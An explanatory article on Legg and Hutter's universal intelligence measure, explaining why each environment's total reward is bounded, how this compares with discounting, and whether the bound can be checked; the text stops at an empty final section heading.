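# Reward Bounds in Universal Intelligence Measures: Purpose, Design and Known Weaknesses

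## What is a universal intelligence measure, and how does it define an environment?

A universal intelligence measure is a formula that gives an agent a single score for how well it does across every environment a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a learning algorithm, a dog or a person pushing buttons. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed the best-known measure of this kind. They began it at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland, where Hutter was supervising Legg's doctorate.

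A universal intelligence measure is meant to apply even to machines that might share neither our senses nor our bodies, which tests made for humans cannot do. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that an IQ score places a person within a population, and that a population of machines would change every time the technology improved. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, favours the imitation of human habits, including typing errors, and gives only a pass or a fail. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) argues for a measure over a yes-or-no definition because intelligence comes in degrees and any pass mark would be arbitrary.

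Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into a single phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their measure defines each part of that phrase mathematically.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent sends signals called actions to its environment and receives signals called perceptions in return. It also needs some way to know its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then the agent's goal could never change. A tester could explain the goal in words, but that would exclude agents without language, such as dogs and cats.

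Legg and Hutter use rewards to give an agent its goal, as animal trainers do. Part of each perception is a number, the reward, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can. This aim never changes, but the task can be anything, because the environment determines what earns reward, whether that is winning a game, solving a puzzle or keeping a reactor within safe limits. Specifying an environment is therefore enough to set the agent a task. A weakness of this method, well known to animal psychologists, is that a low score may mean either that the agent could not solve the task or only that it was slow to find out what the task was.

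This arrangement is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the Two Coins Game. In each cycle, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the environment is everything that tosses coins and pays out money. The action is the guess, the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 0 or 1 dollar.

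To make this exact, Legg and Hutter fix a finite set of possible actions and a finite set of possible perceptions. Each perception is a pair, an observation and a reward, and each reward is a fraction between 0 and 1. Agent and environment take turns, starting with the environment, and the record of everything sent so far is the history:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

where o stands for observation, r for reward and a for action. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis, has the agent move first, which changes the numbering and little else. A player who guesses 1, sees two heads and wins nothing, then guesses 1 again, sees one head and wins, has on that convention the history 1, (2, 0), 1, (1, 1).

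An agent, written π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. For example, π(a₃ | o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃) is the probability that the agent's third action is a₃, given the history before it. An agent that never randomises gives probability 1 to a single action each time. The definition does not restrict how the rule works internally.

An environment, written μ, is a rule of the same shape facing the other way. It takes the history, including the agent's latest action, and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. With fair coins, the rule for the Two Coins Game fits in a small table:

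| Latest guess | No heads | One head | Two heads | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4, pays 1 | 1/2, pays 0 | 1/4, pays 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4, pays 0 | 1/2, pays 1 | 1/4, pays 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, pays 0 | 1/2, pays 0 | 1/4, pays 1 | 1/4 |

Legg and Hutter give a shorter version that combines the losing results of each guess, so the probability that a guess of 0 or 2 is wrong appears as 3/4. An agent that always guesses 1 has an expected reward of half a dollar per cycle, and one that guesses at random has an expected reward of a third of a dollar.

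Always guessing 1 is the best policy here, and it requires no learning. Now suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads then come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%, so always guessing 1 does badly, while an agent that keeps count of the results soon switches to guessing 2. Guessing 2 is the better choice whenever the chance of heads is above two thirds. The biased game is a different environment, with different numbers in the table, and an agent that does well in both games has shown that it can adapt, which success in only one would not show. Because μ may depend on the entire history, a game in which the coins change their bias after the tenth correct guess is also an environment.

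An agent's score in one environment is its value, V, which is the total reward it receives over all cycles, averaged over the possible chance outcomes. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The Two Coins Game as described pays up to a dollar every cycle forever, so it would need smaller and smaller prizes to qualify.

### Which environments count, and how much

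A "wide range" of environments should be as wide as possible, which would mean including every conceivable rule μ. Legg and Hutter reject this choice for two reasons. First, there are uncountably many such rules, more than there are finite descriptions, so some could never be run on a computer as part of a test. Second, most of them would be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate.

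This restriction still allows infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity. It also allows chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. No program can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but a program can easily compute that the probability of heads is one half. Legg and Hutter observe that no law in standard physics, including quantum theory, is known to violate the condition. They acknowledge that this does not prove the universe is computable, but argue that even if it is not, computable approximations would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations.

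A plain average over infinitely many environments is impossible, so some must weigh more than others. The choice of weights is the most consequential step in constructing the measure. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. If the "right" answer depends on a preference for simplicity, a measure of intelligence should on average reward that preference, and giving simple environments more weight achieves this.

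Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures how simple an object is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a trillion digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Program length depends on the computer, so the definition must specify one, called the reference machine. For an environment μ, K(μ) is essentially the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

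The universal weight of an environment is 2^(-K(μ)), so that each extra bit of complexity halves it. Take three invented environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits (real ones would need longer programs), and two agents, a generalist that does fairly well in the simple cases and a specialist that has mastered the complicated one:

| Complexity K | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
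|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives the generalist a score of about 0.088 and the specialist 0.017. Perfect play in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to the score.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intricate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity is high, so its weight is low, yet an agent that does nothing succeeds in it. They weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns how likely a hypothesis is to be true, which doesn't depend on how easily an agent could earn reward if it were true.

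### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is that same weighted sum carried out over every permitted environment:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E**

The set E contains every computable environment that respects the limit on total reward, and it represents the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition. V(π, μ) represents the "ability to achieve goals", where the goal is whatever μ rewards. The factor 2^(-K(μ)) applies Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight, and π is the agent being measured, whatever its inner workings. The sum is also the agent's expected reward in an environment picked at random, with the universal weights as the probabilities.

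A few examples show how the formula ranks agents. A random agent scores low because it exploits no regularity, though it still collects reward in environments that give it regardless of action. An agent that records which action earned reward after each observation, and mostly repeats what worked, should score higher, because a great many environments have at least that much regularity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess-only machine, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. An agent that could only predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… would outscore it, because those environments have such short programs, a result Legg calls somewhat counter-intuitive. He wrote in 2008 that, by this standard, AI had gone backwards as it turned to ever narrower systems. This could be an insight about the field or a sign that the formula gives too much weight to trivial environments,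 and the formula itself provides no way to decide between the two.

### AIXI and the earlier ordering of agents

The measure grew out of a theory of ideal agents. An agent that knew μ exactly could calculate the expected reward of each action over all possible futures and take the action with the highest. Real agents do not know μ. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff addressed the same problem in the simpler setting of sequence prediction by mixing together all computable hypotheses, with more weight on the simpler ones. Hutter extended this approach to agents that act. His agent, AIXI, plans as if its environment were drawn according to the universal weights, and revises the odds on each environment as its history grows. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a theoretical upper limit.

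From the start, Hutter wanted to rank agents as well as describe an ideal one. In the earliest version of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter reasons that intelligence decreases gradually from humans down to bacteria and crystals, so the best one can hope for is an order relation among systems. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) defines one agent as at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible history, its expected future reward under the universal weights is at least as high. AIXI ranks highest because it maximises the quantity being compared. The condition is hard for ordinary agents to meet, and two agents are left unranked if each does better than the other after some histories.

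Υ compares expected reward only from the first cycle onwards, so it gives every agent a number and any two agents can be compared. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes it as a variant of the order relation, and in the 2007 account AIXI's score is the highest possible. This is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because AIXI and the measure use the same weights. Legg recognised this problem, so he built the measure up from the informal definition instead of working backwards from AIXI.

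### A definition, and one that depends on a machine

Υ is uncomputable because its weights depend on K, which is itself uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter explicitly present Υ as a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any regularity. Statisticians can't check a sequence for every regularity, so they check for many, but they still use the definition to know what to look for. A practical test would sample a finite number of environments and replace K with something computable. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest Levin's Kt complexity, which accounts for a program's running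 time as well as its length.

The other weakness is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one, and for many purposes that is harmless. In Υ, however, K is in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between two simple machines would matter little for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, if the choice of machine is free, one can be contrived on which AIXI scores close to zero, and another on which a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Their proofs use a variant of Υ with a larger class of environments and with discounting, which multiplies later rewards by ever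 smaller factors. They concluded that such intelligence scores are relative to the machine, and that no one had yet found a natural machine to prefer.

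## Why does total reward have to be bounded?

Computing Υ involves two sums with infinitely many terms, one over the cycles in each environment and one over the environments. Either sum can be infinite, which would make the score useless for comparing agents. Limiting every environment's total reward to 1 keeps both sums finite.

### Rewards that never stop

The Two Coins Game never ends. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 wins about 5,000 dollars on average over 10,000 cycles, and one that guesses at random wins about 3,300. Over all cycles, both expected totals are infinite, so V gives both agents the same value. The game also has a positive weight in Υ, and a positive weight times infinity is infinity, so both agents would have infinite universal intelligence however they did in other environments.

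Infinite totals also hide differences in learning speed. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick earner has about 90 and the slow explorer 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 cycles. Over an unlimited number of cycles both totals are infinite, so comparing them can't show which agent is better. That depends on how much early reward matters compared with late reward.

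Stopping the count after a fixed number of cycles makes the totals finite, but the ranking then depends on the number chosen. The quick earner wins if the count stops before 640 cycles and loses if it stops later. Hutter (2006) adds in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent's lifetime is often unknown in advance, because how long people let a system run depends on how well it performs.

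Another option is to take the average reward per cycle over an endless run. This separates the quick earner (0.9) from the slow explorer (1.0), but rewards in any finite stretch of time have no effect on the result. Legg and Hutter give an example where the agent picks 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives the number it picked. One agent always picks at random. Another picks 0 for 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and picks at random from then on. By cycle 5,000 the second agent has 4,900 and the first about 2,500, yet both have a long-run average of one half. Sometimes the average never settles. If an agent earns 1 for one cycle, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

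If rewards can be negative, the running total can stay finite and still never settle on a value. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes an environment that pays −1 and +1 in turn, whatever the agent does. The running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever, so no agent's value is defined there.

### Finite totals with an infinite sum

If E contained only environments that eventually stop giving reward, every V would be finite, but Υ could still be infinite because it sums over infinitely many environments.

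For each whole number j, let the environment μⱼ give a reward of 1 per cycle for 2^j cycles, whatever the agent does, and nothing afterwards, for a total of 2^j. A program for μⱼ consists of a fixed set of instructions plus the number j, which has about log₂ j binary digits. The program must also mark where the number ends. It can do this by writing each digit twice and finishing with an unequal pair, so that j takes up about 2 log₂ j bits. The complexity K(μⱼ) is therefore at most 2 log₂ j + c, where the constant c covers the fixed instructions, and the weight of μⱼ is at least 2^(-c)/j².

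Raising j by 1 doubles the total reward but hardly lowers the weight:

| j | Total reward, 2^j | Weight, apart from the constant 2^(-c) | Weight times total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1/25 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1/400 | about 2,600 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1/1,600 | about 690 million |

The constant shrinks every entry in the last column by the same factor, so it cannot stop the growth, and Υ is infinite. Because these environments give reward whatever the agent does, this holds for every agent, including one that does nothing.

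The sum is also infinite if the length of the rewarded period, N, runs through all the whole numbers. Powers of two only make this easier to see. By an inequality that Hutter gives for K, each environment's weight is at least a constant divided by N log² N. Multiplying by the total reward, N, gives at least a constant divided by log² N, which shrinks too slowly for the sum to be finite.

In these examples, no single reward exceeds 1 and every environment's total is finite, so these two conditions are not enough, even together. The simplest sufficient condition is a single upper bound on total reward that applies to every environment.

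Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a more general result about agents that choose by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are. Such an agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data. The probabilities need not be computable, but they must stay above some positive computable function, as the universal weights do. Under these conditions, the expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

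The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, B(n), defined as the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on a given input. B(n) exceeds any computable function of n infinitely often. For each n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis whose utility is at least B(n), while the inverse of its probability is at most some computable function of n. The utility therefore exceeds the inverse of the probability infinitely often, and each time it does, utility times probability is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

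*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that interact with an environment in cycles, as AIXI does. If utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any chosen level, then every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. Experience doesn't help, because infinitely many of the environments that cause this problem fit any finite history, and ruling out other environments can only raise the probability of those that remain.

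Total reward without an upper limit is a utility function of this kind. De Blanc lists several solutions, including a smaller set of environments and a utility function that no program can compute, and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. Legg and Hutter's bound combines a smaller set of environments with bounded utility. Utility is still total reward, but E contains only environments in which total reward stays within the bound.

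### Why the bound keeps Υ between 0 and 1

Rewards are never negative, so V is at least 0 for every agent. The total reward in any environment in E is at most 1, so V, which is an average of such totals, is also at most 1. The remaining step is to show that the weights add up to no more than 1.

This follows from how the reference machine reads programs. Legg and Hutter use a prefix machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. Imagine feeding the machine random coin tosses as its program. The tosses spell out a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(-ℓ). They can never spell out two different programs, since one would have to begin with the other. The probabilities for all programs therefore add up to at most 1. The universal weights are some of these probabilities, one for the shortest program of each environment, so they too add up to at most 1. Hence:

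**0 ≤ Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ) ≤ Σ 2^(-K(μ)) ≤ 1**

No agent's score reaches either end of the range. E contains some environments that never give reward, so their weight adds nothing to any agent's score, and others that reward every agent whatever it does.

The number 1 is only a convenient unit, which Legg adopts "without loss of generality". *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) requires only that the weights have a finite sum, which keeps Υ finite but not necessarily below 1. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* allows negative rewards and requires every value to lie between −1 and 1, so the score stays in that range by the same reasoning.

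Later papers often cover the bound in a single line. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a "technical constraint", and *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains it as a way to compare performance over a potentially infinite number of steps. But the bound also affects how much early rewards count relative to late ones, which reinforcement learning normally settles by discounting.

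### Discounting

Geometric discounting multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ^i, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 in cycle 10 and about 0.004 in cycle 100. Hutter gives one natural reason for this rule. If an agent survives each cycle with probability γ, then γ^i is the probability that it survives to collect the reward in cycle i.

Legg and Hutter write the discounted value as a weighted average of the rewards:

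**V = (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …), averaged over the possible chance outcomes**

Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so V does too, in every environment. The proof above then goes through with no limit on total reward, and the Two Coins Game could stay in E unchanged. Discounting is thus a complete remedy for both infinities. Its drawback is that somebody has to choose γ, and the choice can reverse a ranking. If the quick earner gets 0.9 from the first cycle, the two agents score as follows:

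| γ | 1/(1-γ) | Quick earner | Slow explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 cycles | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 cycles | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 cycles | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The ranking of the two agents reverses at a γ of about 0.9983. Legg's thesis has a similar pair, in which one agent earns 0.5 per cycle from the start and the other earns 0.1 per cycle for 90 cycles and 1 per cycle after that. Their ranking reverses at about 0.991. Nothing about the agents determines which side of either threshold is correct.

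The second column of the table is the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.95 it is 20 cycles, which carry about 64% of the total weight, so rewards after that still count. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the smallest number of cycles that contains all but a chosen fraction ε of the remaining weight. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 1%, this is 90 cycles. Under either definition, a geometric horizon stays the same length however much experience the agent has.

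Legg and Hutter consider a fixed horizon unacceptable in a universal measure because for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking 5 cycles ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Hutter's 2006 paper describes a related problem with slot machines whose payout rates are unknown. For any discount factor γ below 1, the best policy can settle permanently on an inferior machine, because the gain from exploring further comes too late to be worth much after discounting. Moving γ closer to 1 lengthens the horizon but doesn't remove it, and Hutter warns that the policy obtained in the limit can perform very poorly.

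Near-harmonic discounting replaces γ^i with 1/i², so the agent's horizon grows with its age. With a close variant, 1/(i(i+1)), the weights from cycle k onwards add up to exactly 1/k, and those from cycle 2k onwards add up to half that. At cycle 10, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 cycles, and at cycle 1,000 it lies in the next 1,000. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead. The rule needs no global time scale. It also keeps an agent's plans consistent as time passes, because each weight is attached to a cycle number and not to a delay.

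Even so, near-harmonic discounting penalizes slow learners when it starts at the first cycle, as it does in Υ. Under the 1/(i(i+1)) variant, the first reward carries half the weight and the first 80 carry almost 99%, so the slow explorer scores only 0.21. An agent facing the same choice at cycle 1,000 would do better to explore, because the value from then on would be 0.94 with exploration and 0.90 without it.

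The rule is also not entirely free of parameters. Hutter's table of discounts includes the general form 1/i^(1+ε), whose horizon is about (2^(1/ε) − 1) times the agent's age. The horizon equals the agent's age when ε = 1, which is the near-harmonic case. It is three times the age when ε = 0.5 and about a thousand times the age when ε = 0.1.

### The case for a bound

Legg and Hutter's main argument against geometric discounting is that it doesn't settle how to weigh early reward against late reward, because someone still has to choose γ. Each γ gives a different ranking, and they want a single definition of intelligence rather than a family of them. Near-harmonic discounting largely avoids this objection, and they acknowledge its attractions, but they prefer the bound because they consider it simpler and more general.

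Legg and Hutter reason that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and expresses a preference about when rewards should come. If no environment can give more than 1 in total, the sum is finite without discounting, and the timing of rewards in each environment expresses the preference. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 2^(-k) in cycle k if its action differs from its previous one. Half of the total reward is available in the first cycle, so this environment strongly favours agents that find the pattern quickly. Another environment could offer a thousandth of a point in each of 1,000 cycles, which would weight them equally. Legg argues that, because E contains every environment that respects the bound, it represents every possible temporal preference.

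Hutter came close to this idea in 2003, when he favoured a "universal discount" that multiplies the reward in cycle k by 2^(-K(k)). These factors have a finite sum, and the resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. Hutter liked this discount partly because an environment could imitate any steeper one by giving smaller rewards. The bound goes further, removing the common discount and leaving the whole schedule to the environment.

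The drawback of bounding total reward, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that it places an extra condition on environments. The bound also limits only the total reward an environment gives and leaves the timing of that reward unrestricted.

The measure is still not neutral about time when total reward is bounded, because the universal weights determine how much each reward schedule counts. A schedule that halves the reward every cycle has a short description and can get a large weight, while an intricate schedule gets a small one. Which descriptions are short depends on the reference machine, so the bound removes the free parameter γ but leaves the relative importance of early and late rewards partly dependent on the choice of machine.

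Later papers differ on whether to discount rewards explicitly. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* follows Legg and Hutter in leaving any discounting to the environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts the factor γ^i back into their formula to make clear that the sum converges. Explicit discounting remains standard in work on AIXI itself. For example, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines the agent's value with discount factors that must have a finite sum.

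## How is the bound written, and can it be enforced?

Legg and Hutter state in words that the total reward an environment returns "can never exceed 1". The inequality they derive from this, V ≤ 1, is weaker because V is an average, which can be at most 1 even if the total reward exceeds 1 in some outcomes. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) adopts the weaker condition, defining an environment μ as reward-bounded if V(π, μ) ≤ 1 for every agent π.

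The two versions of the bound can differ when rewards are random. Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads, it gives a reward of 1 in each of the first two cycles and 0 afterwards; on tails, it always gives 0. Every agent's expected total reward is 1, so the environment satisfies Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's definition. It violates Legg and Hutter's because the total is 2 half the time.

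Halving the rewards would fix that environment, but rescaling doesn't always work. Suppose an environment tosses a coin every cycle, gives a reward of 1 for each head and stops permanently at the first tail. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is again 1, but the actual total can exceed any number if the run of heads is long enough.

The two versions differ only if the environment itself involves chance. Without chance, a fixed sequence of actions always produces the same total reward, which is the value V of an agent that plays that sequence. Limiting V for every agent therefore limits every possible total. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo writes the expected total as equal to the plain sum of rewards, which is correct without chance but not in general.

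Either version keeps Υ finite, since the proof needs only V ≤ 1. The stricter one turns out to be much easier to enforce.

### Versions with negative rewards

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards from −1 to 1. They call an environment well-behaved if it is computable and if, for every agent, the expected total reward converges to a value between −1 and 1.

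This condition restricts only where the total reward ends up, so the running total can go outside the bound along the way. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for five cycles, then −1 for five, then 0 forever is well-behaved, even though its running total reaches 5. Alexander and Hutter prove that reversing the sign of every reward keeps a well-behaved environment well-behaved. Subtracting 1 from every reward, the other obvious way to turn rewards into punishments, doesn't always do so, because it turns an environment that always gives 0 into one that gives −1 every cycle forever.

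A well-behaved environment can still give different agents the same value. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, describe a "Garden of Eden" that gives a reward of 1 at the start and takes it back the first time the agent chooses a forbidden action, so the final total is 1 or 0. An agent that chooses the forbidden action with probability 1% per cycle has about a 37% chance of still having its reward after 100 cycles. Over an endless run, it is certain to choose that action eventually, so its value is 0, the same as that of an agent that chooses the forbidden action 99% of the time.

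Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, considers two other conditions, both for deterministic agents and environments. One keeps the nth reward between −2^(-n) and 2^(-n), so the total stays between −1 and 1. This also limits how much reward can come late, because everything after the tenth reward adds up to less than a thousandth. The other condition, which he adopts because it is more general, requires only that the total converge for every agent. It sets no common limit, and the environments μⱼ that made Υ infinite in the previous section would all satisfy it. Alexander doesn't need a common limit because he doesn't add up rewards across environments. To compare two agents, he counts each environment as a vote for whichever earned more, regardless of the margin.

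### The bound must hold for every agent

Υ is supposed to score any agent, so an environment's rewards have to stay within the bound whatever the agent does. This applies even to agents no computer could run, since Legg and Hutter allow an agent to be an uncomputable function.

Testing a sample of agents cannot establish that an environment respects the bound. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two actions in which a single sequence of n actions leads to a complicated region and all the others lead to simple ones. The same design could hide rewards that exceed the bound. Suppose a two-action environment gives no reward unless the agent's first 20 actions match a secret sequence, and then gives a reward of 1 per cycle forever. A random agent has about one chance in a million of matching the sequence, so a tester who ran that agent a thousand times would almost certainly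 see a total of 0 every time. The environment still breaks the bound, because some agent plays the secret sequence.

### Three published examples

The published examples below satisfy the bound by halving the available reward each cycle. In all of them the environment moves first, so the reward in cycle 1 comes before any action. Taking that first reward as 0 gives these totals:

| Environment | Most it can pay in cycle k | A weak policy | The best policy |
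|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation game | 2^(-k) | 1/8 (act at random) | 1/4 (always alternate) |
| Playground slide | 2^(-k) | 1/32 (always rest) | 1/6 (always climb) |
| Three buttons | 2^(-(k-1)), from cycle 2 | 1/3 (always press the first button) | 1 (always press the matching button) |

The alternation game from the previous section rewards an agent for changing its action. The first possible reward comes in cycle 3, when there are two actions to compare, so a perfect alternator receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …, or 1/4. A random agent changes its action half the time, so its expected total is half as much. Legg and Hutter use the game to show the value of memory. An agent that records only which action has been rewarded cannot learn to alternate, while one that also remembers its previous action can.

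The slide tests whether an agent looks ahead. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(-k-4). Climbing gives nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down, whatever it does, and receives 2^(-k), where k is now the number of that next cycle. An agent that always rests receives a total of 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32. One that climbs at every opportunity is rewarded in cycles 3, 5, 7 and so on, for a total of 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6. The reward for sliding is eight times the resting reward given up one cycle earlier, but an agent that considers only the next reward will never climb on purpose.

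In the third example, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and a robot earns a reward by pressing the button that matches the cell. The first press can earn 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time, so its value is 1/3, out of a maximum of 1.

The second column of the table is enough to check the bound. In each row, the largest possible rewards in each cycle add up to at most 1 over all cycles. No agent can collect more than these maximums, so the bound holds for every agent.

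Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version of the button game in which a chimpanzee receives a banana, counted as a reward of 1, at the start and after every correct press. This version breaks the bound at the first correct press. They note that an experimenter can score an ape with the shrinking rewards and still give it a whole banana whenever the reward is above zero.

Halving the reward forever conflicts with another part of the formal setup, in which perceptions, and therefore rewards, come from a finite set. The 2006 paper by Legg and Hutter explicitly requires a finite set of rewards. Such a set has a smallest positive reward. If that is 0.001, an environment can give at most 1,000 positive rewards before it reaches the bound. Their 2007 examples avoid this problem by allowing every fraction between 0 and 1 as a reward. Under the expected-total version, an environment could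 instead give a reward of 1 with probability 2^(-k), which has the same expected value as giving 2^(-k) with certainty and needs only the rewards 0 and 1. It might then give a reward of 1 more than once, which the stricter version forbids.

### The schedule inside the environment

The bound lets each environment set the timing of its rewards, so the same behaviour can have very different values. In the three-button game, an agent might press the first button for its first ten presses and the correct one from then on. If the rewards halve with each press, its value is 0.334, barely better than never learning. If the game instead offers a thousandth of a point for each of 1,000 presses, its value is 0.993.

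Hernández-Orallo objects that the bound only hides the choice of a discount function. Anyone can make an environment reward-bounded by dividing its reward in cycle i by 2^i, or by applying any other discount factors that sum to at most 1. The discount function is then "hardwired in the environment", and the reference machine determines its weight. He considers this basically the same as dropping the bound and drawing a discount function at random from the same machine.

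A short calculation supports much of the objection. Suppose each program splits into a game, which produces raw rewards, and a schedule d, which multiplies the raw reward in cycle k by d(k). The factors of each schedule add up to at most 1. The weight of the combination is then roughly 2^(-K(game)) times 2^(-K(d)). If an agent plays a game the same way under every schedule, its raw reward in cycle k counts towards Υ in proportion to

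**D(k) = Σ 2^(-K(d)) · d(k), summed over all computable schedules d**

The discount function D is the same for every game. It equals, within a constant factor, 2^(-K(k)), the universal discount that Hutter favoured in 2003. For agents and environments of this kind, the bound amounts to a discount set by the reference machine.

However, the equivalence is incomplete. Agents see the rewards after scaling and may act differently when the rewards shrink quickly. An environment can also make its schedule depend on what the agent does, which a discount based only on the cycle number can't reproduce. For example, the environment can give half of its remaining reward budget for each correct answer, so that the first correct answer earns 1/2 whether it comes in cycle 2 or cycle 2,000.

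Hernández-Orallo is therefore right that the choice of discounting remains. But Legg and Hutter don't have to make it separately, since they need a reference machine anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more explicit, listing a time horizon or discounting scheme among the assumptions behind AIXI's optimality.

### Checking a program

In 2006, Legg and Hutter called the bound an "easily implemented constraint" on how an environment generates rewards. Five years later, Legg and Joel Veness wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that in practice "we have no way of knowing if a program will respect the bound". The two statements are compatible. It is easy to write an environment that respects the bound, but Legg and Veness wanted to use randomly drawn programs as tests, so they would have had to check programs that nobody had designed to comply.

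No general procedure can check whether an environment respects the bound. For any program P, we can build an environment that runs one step of P in each cycle and gives a reward of 0 while P is running and 1 per cycle after P finishes. The total reward is 0 if P never finishes, which respects the bound, and infinite if it does, which breaks it. A procedure that could check every environment could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

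When rewards can't be negative, a tester can add up the rewards over longer and longer sequences of actions, and will eventually find a violation if the total can ever exceed 1. But the search may go on forever without confirming that an environment stays within the bound. If rewards can be negative, even a violation is hard to establish, because later punishments can bring a running total of 5 back to 0.

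In their test, Legg and Veness replaced the bound on total reward with a limit on the reward in each cycle, and they ran every trial for a fixed number of cycles.

### Enforcing the bound with a budget

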